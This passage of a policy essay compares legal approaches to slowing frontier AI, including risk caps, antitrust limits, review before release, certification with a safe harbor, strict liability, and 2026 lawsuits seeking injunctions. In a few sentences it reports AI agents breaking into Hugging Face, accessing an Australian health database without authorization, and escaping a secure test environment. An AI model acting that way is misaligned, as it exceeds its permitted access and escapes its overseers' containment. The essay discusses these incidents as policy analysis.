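But the cap is also the easiest option to abuse. A government that disliked a company could press the assessors to rate it more dangerous, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. Companies would press them for lower ratings. By contrast, a minimum share of computing power is the same for every developer. An official might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but an investigator could compare the company's records with the rule.

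The cap would also leave companies with a good deal of legal uncertainty. A developer would know the limit was 1 percent but could not know, before training a model, how the assessors would judge it. It could at least ask them, and improve its chances by making the model safer.

### When unclear law discourages a slowdown

Unclear antitrust law makes it harder for companies to adopt such limits by agreement. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argued that rivals who agree to progress more slowly are cheating customers of the better products that competition would bring (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

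The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had already seen the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least make them possible.

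Uncertainty about antitrust law works against the people who want AI slowed. A company that might owe antitrust damages has good reason not to discuss the pace of development with its competitors, and no company wants to slow down alone. Congress could solve this by exempting such talks or by imposing the same limit on every company.

### Review before release

Amodei asked for binding regulation in June, two days before the government forced Fable off the market. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

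Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes how a statute might do this. The statute would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results, issue a risk report every six months, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

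Anthropic offers several ways to enforce this and does not insist on one. In the strongest version, an agency could act if

- a company had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

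The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Congress could require the agency to go to court first and to treat equally capable models alike.

With all these protections, the June order would have been much harder to issue. Officials would have had to find that Fable posed a significant risk of catastrophe and explain why they left GPT-5.5 alone. People would still argue about what counts as "significant", but a developer would know which tests to run and whom to persuade.

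The review would do little to slow development, because every penalty in the proposal except the fines concerns release or use by customers. The risk reports would cover unusually dangerous internal models, so outsiders would at least learn about them.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private organizations to write safety and security standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join and passed would get a safe harbor, so people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer for damages.

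A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The commission could also withdraw a careless auditor's license, which would end the protection of every developer that auditor had certified. This would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. The safe harbor would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could not have relied on it after its models broke into Hugging Face.

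Suppose a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $300 million a year, and certification would shield it from those claims but cost $200 million in audits and extra safeguards. The developer would get certified and save $100 million. If its board disliked unknown odds, it would be willing to pay even more. The plan therefore uses companies' dislike of legal uncertainty to get them to take precautions, whereas deliberate uncertainty gives them no way to earn relief by being careful.

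Ball's plan was not meant to slow AI and probably wouldn't. A certified company could train models as fast as it liked, and one that thought lawsuits were unlikely could skip certification. Anthropic rejects the plan's central bargain because it thinks a company that obeys federal safety rules should get no immunity or safe harbor from state law.

### Making developers pay for harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to rely on lawsuits instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), he argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful it was. The developer could then decide which precautions were worth their cost without having to guess how much care a jury would think reasonable.

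No company could pay for a true catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to order payment. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose that releasing a model brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of a minor accident with the same cause. If courts awarded $10 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for the larger risk and would have the right incentive to reduce it. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they could not avoid paying by going bankrupt.

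This would require courts to change the law, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened. If one jury put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, the damages would differ tenfold. Strict liability therefore makes it clearer when a company has to pay but leaves the amount very uncertain.

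Ball objects that liability would leave the first serious rules for AI to judges and juries with no special knowledge of it, in whichever cases happened to reach them. He argues that a single bad ruling could set the industry back by months. He also points out that fraud victims can't sue the phone company because a swindler used a telephone. But he accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes and harms people, the accident that most worries people who want AI slowed.

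AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that state officials may lack the expertise to enforce the AI laws their legislatures are considering, and that companies may concentrate on paperwork instead of safety. It cites an unusually strict Rhode Island bill that would make developers pay for some injuries even if they had taken considerable care. But the article concedes that injury law has adapted well to new products in the past. Courts could learn from a series of small AI accidents, but they would learn too late if the first serious accident was a catastrophe.

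Unlike a review before release, liability applies to internal development. A company that might have to pay for a break-in by an unreleased prototype has a reason to contain the prototype better, and perhaps to train it later. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the damages, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement did not noticeably slow the company down.

### Suing before the harm occurs

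In November 2026, the campaign groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to stop frontier development altogether. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents reportedly attacked computer systems without human direction, such as unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, Weil's insurance requirement could not cover the worst cases.

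The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of the complaint, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported. They also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that developing AGI is itself an unlawful business practice and that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

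Advocacy groups suing to freeze new AI models have to show that the companies have already harmed them. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful that such lawsuits can stop AI before a disaster.

State governments are trying something similar. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, September 28, 2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

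After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Fortune had already reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training because its agents had escaped from a secure test environment again. That escape explains the pause better than the legal threat does, although the lawsuits may have made OpenAI more cautious about resuming.

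If the nonprofits won, the order they seek would be strict but only partly clear. A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology than the old one, and the judge would have to decide whether it was more capable. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, so Amazon, for example, could continue. Until a judge rules, the suit adds to the companies' legal uncertainty, but they have little reason to wait for a decision because they do not know when it will come.

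### How the alternatives compare

The table gives rough judgments, and assumes that Congress or the courts adopt each policy in the form described above.

| Policy | How soon it could start | Effect on internal development | Main way around it | Cost to harmless work | Room for favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate uncertainty | Days | Weak if it threatens only release | Keep training and wait | High | Very large |
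| Temporary pause | Soon after a law passes | Very strong | Stockpile data beforehand | Low for users, high for research | Small |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Months after a law passes | Strong | Disguise development as customer use | Low for users, high for new developers | Small |
| Only older models for AI research | Months after a law passes | Strong if AI does most research | Mislabel research | Low | Moderate |
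| Cap on assessed risk | Later, once assessors are ready | Strong if assessors are competent | Influence the assessors | Low | Large |
| Review before release | Months after a law passes | Weak | Use the model internally | Moderate | Moderate |
| Private certification | Months after a law passes | Weak | Don't join | Low | Moderate |
| Strict liability | Gradually, through courts or new laws | Moderate | Go bankrupt, if uninsured | Low | Small |
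| Court order against named companies | Probably years | Very strong | Develop at another company | Low for users, high for research | Moderate |

Deliberate uncertainty's only advantage over the alternatives is speed. People who mainly fear what happens inside the companies should prefer the pause or the minimum shares, because both limit training and leave officials little to decide case by case. Review before release suits people more worried about what criminals could do with a finished model.

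### If Congress does not act

Speed is nevertheless the best argument for uncertainty. Officials can make a company nervous immediately, without defining anything, while most of the clear policies need a new law, which Congress has not passed. Amodei himself complained that legislation moves very slowly while AI moves very fast. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked AI legislation.

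Congress may do more to regulate AI. Democrats won control of it in the November 2026 elections, and Swenson reported that they stress the need for regulation. But President Trump could veto their bills, and he has mostly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

Even without Congress, though, vagueness gives officials no new powers. If an existing law lets them block a model, they can say which models they will block and why. If no law does, a vague threat works only until a company challenges it in court. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require some form of pacing with little preparation, but concedes that some of its options may need Congress.

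Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments know too little about future AI to regulate it strictly now, and should instead prepare to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. They want governments to require developers to report on their models, to protect employees who disclose dangers, to hire far more experts, and to pay for much more testing. They think governments should spend almost without limit on this because the stakes are so high and the burden on companies is so small. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

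They also warn that clear limits can go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability. Companies could read such rules years before they applied.

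Winter and Bullock's plan still depends partly on Congress, which they note passed only 27 laws in 2023. The government can hire people and test models under existing powers, as it does in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, but new reporting duties and protections for employees would probably need legislation. Winter and Bullock also don't want to slow AI, so their plan won't satisfy anyone who thinks a slowdown is already urgent. They decided against asking for broader emergency powers partly because of how the government had treated Anthropic.

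The AI Futures Project is more worried about speed, but it also wants preparation to start now. Its members disagree about whether to slow development sharply today, but all of them support trying moderate pacing, for example by having developers devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to published safety research. They would also choose auditors and negotiate the auditors' access to the companies in advance. If those auditors were already at work when the government decided to slow AI down, they could start checking compliance with a clear limit within days, and a vague threat would lose most of its advantage in speed.
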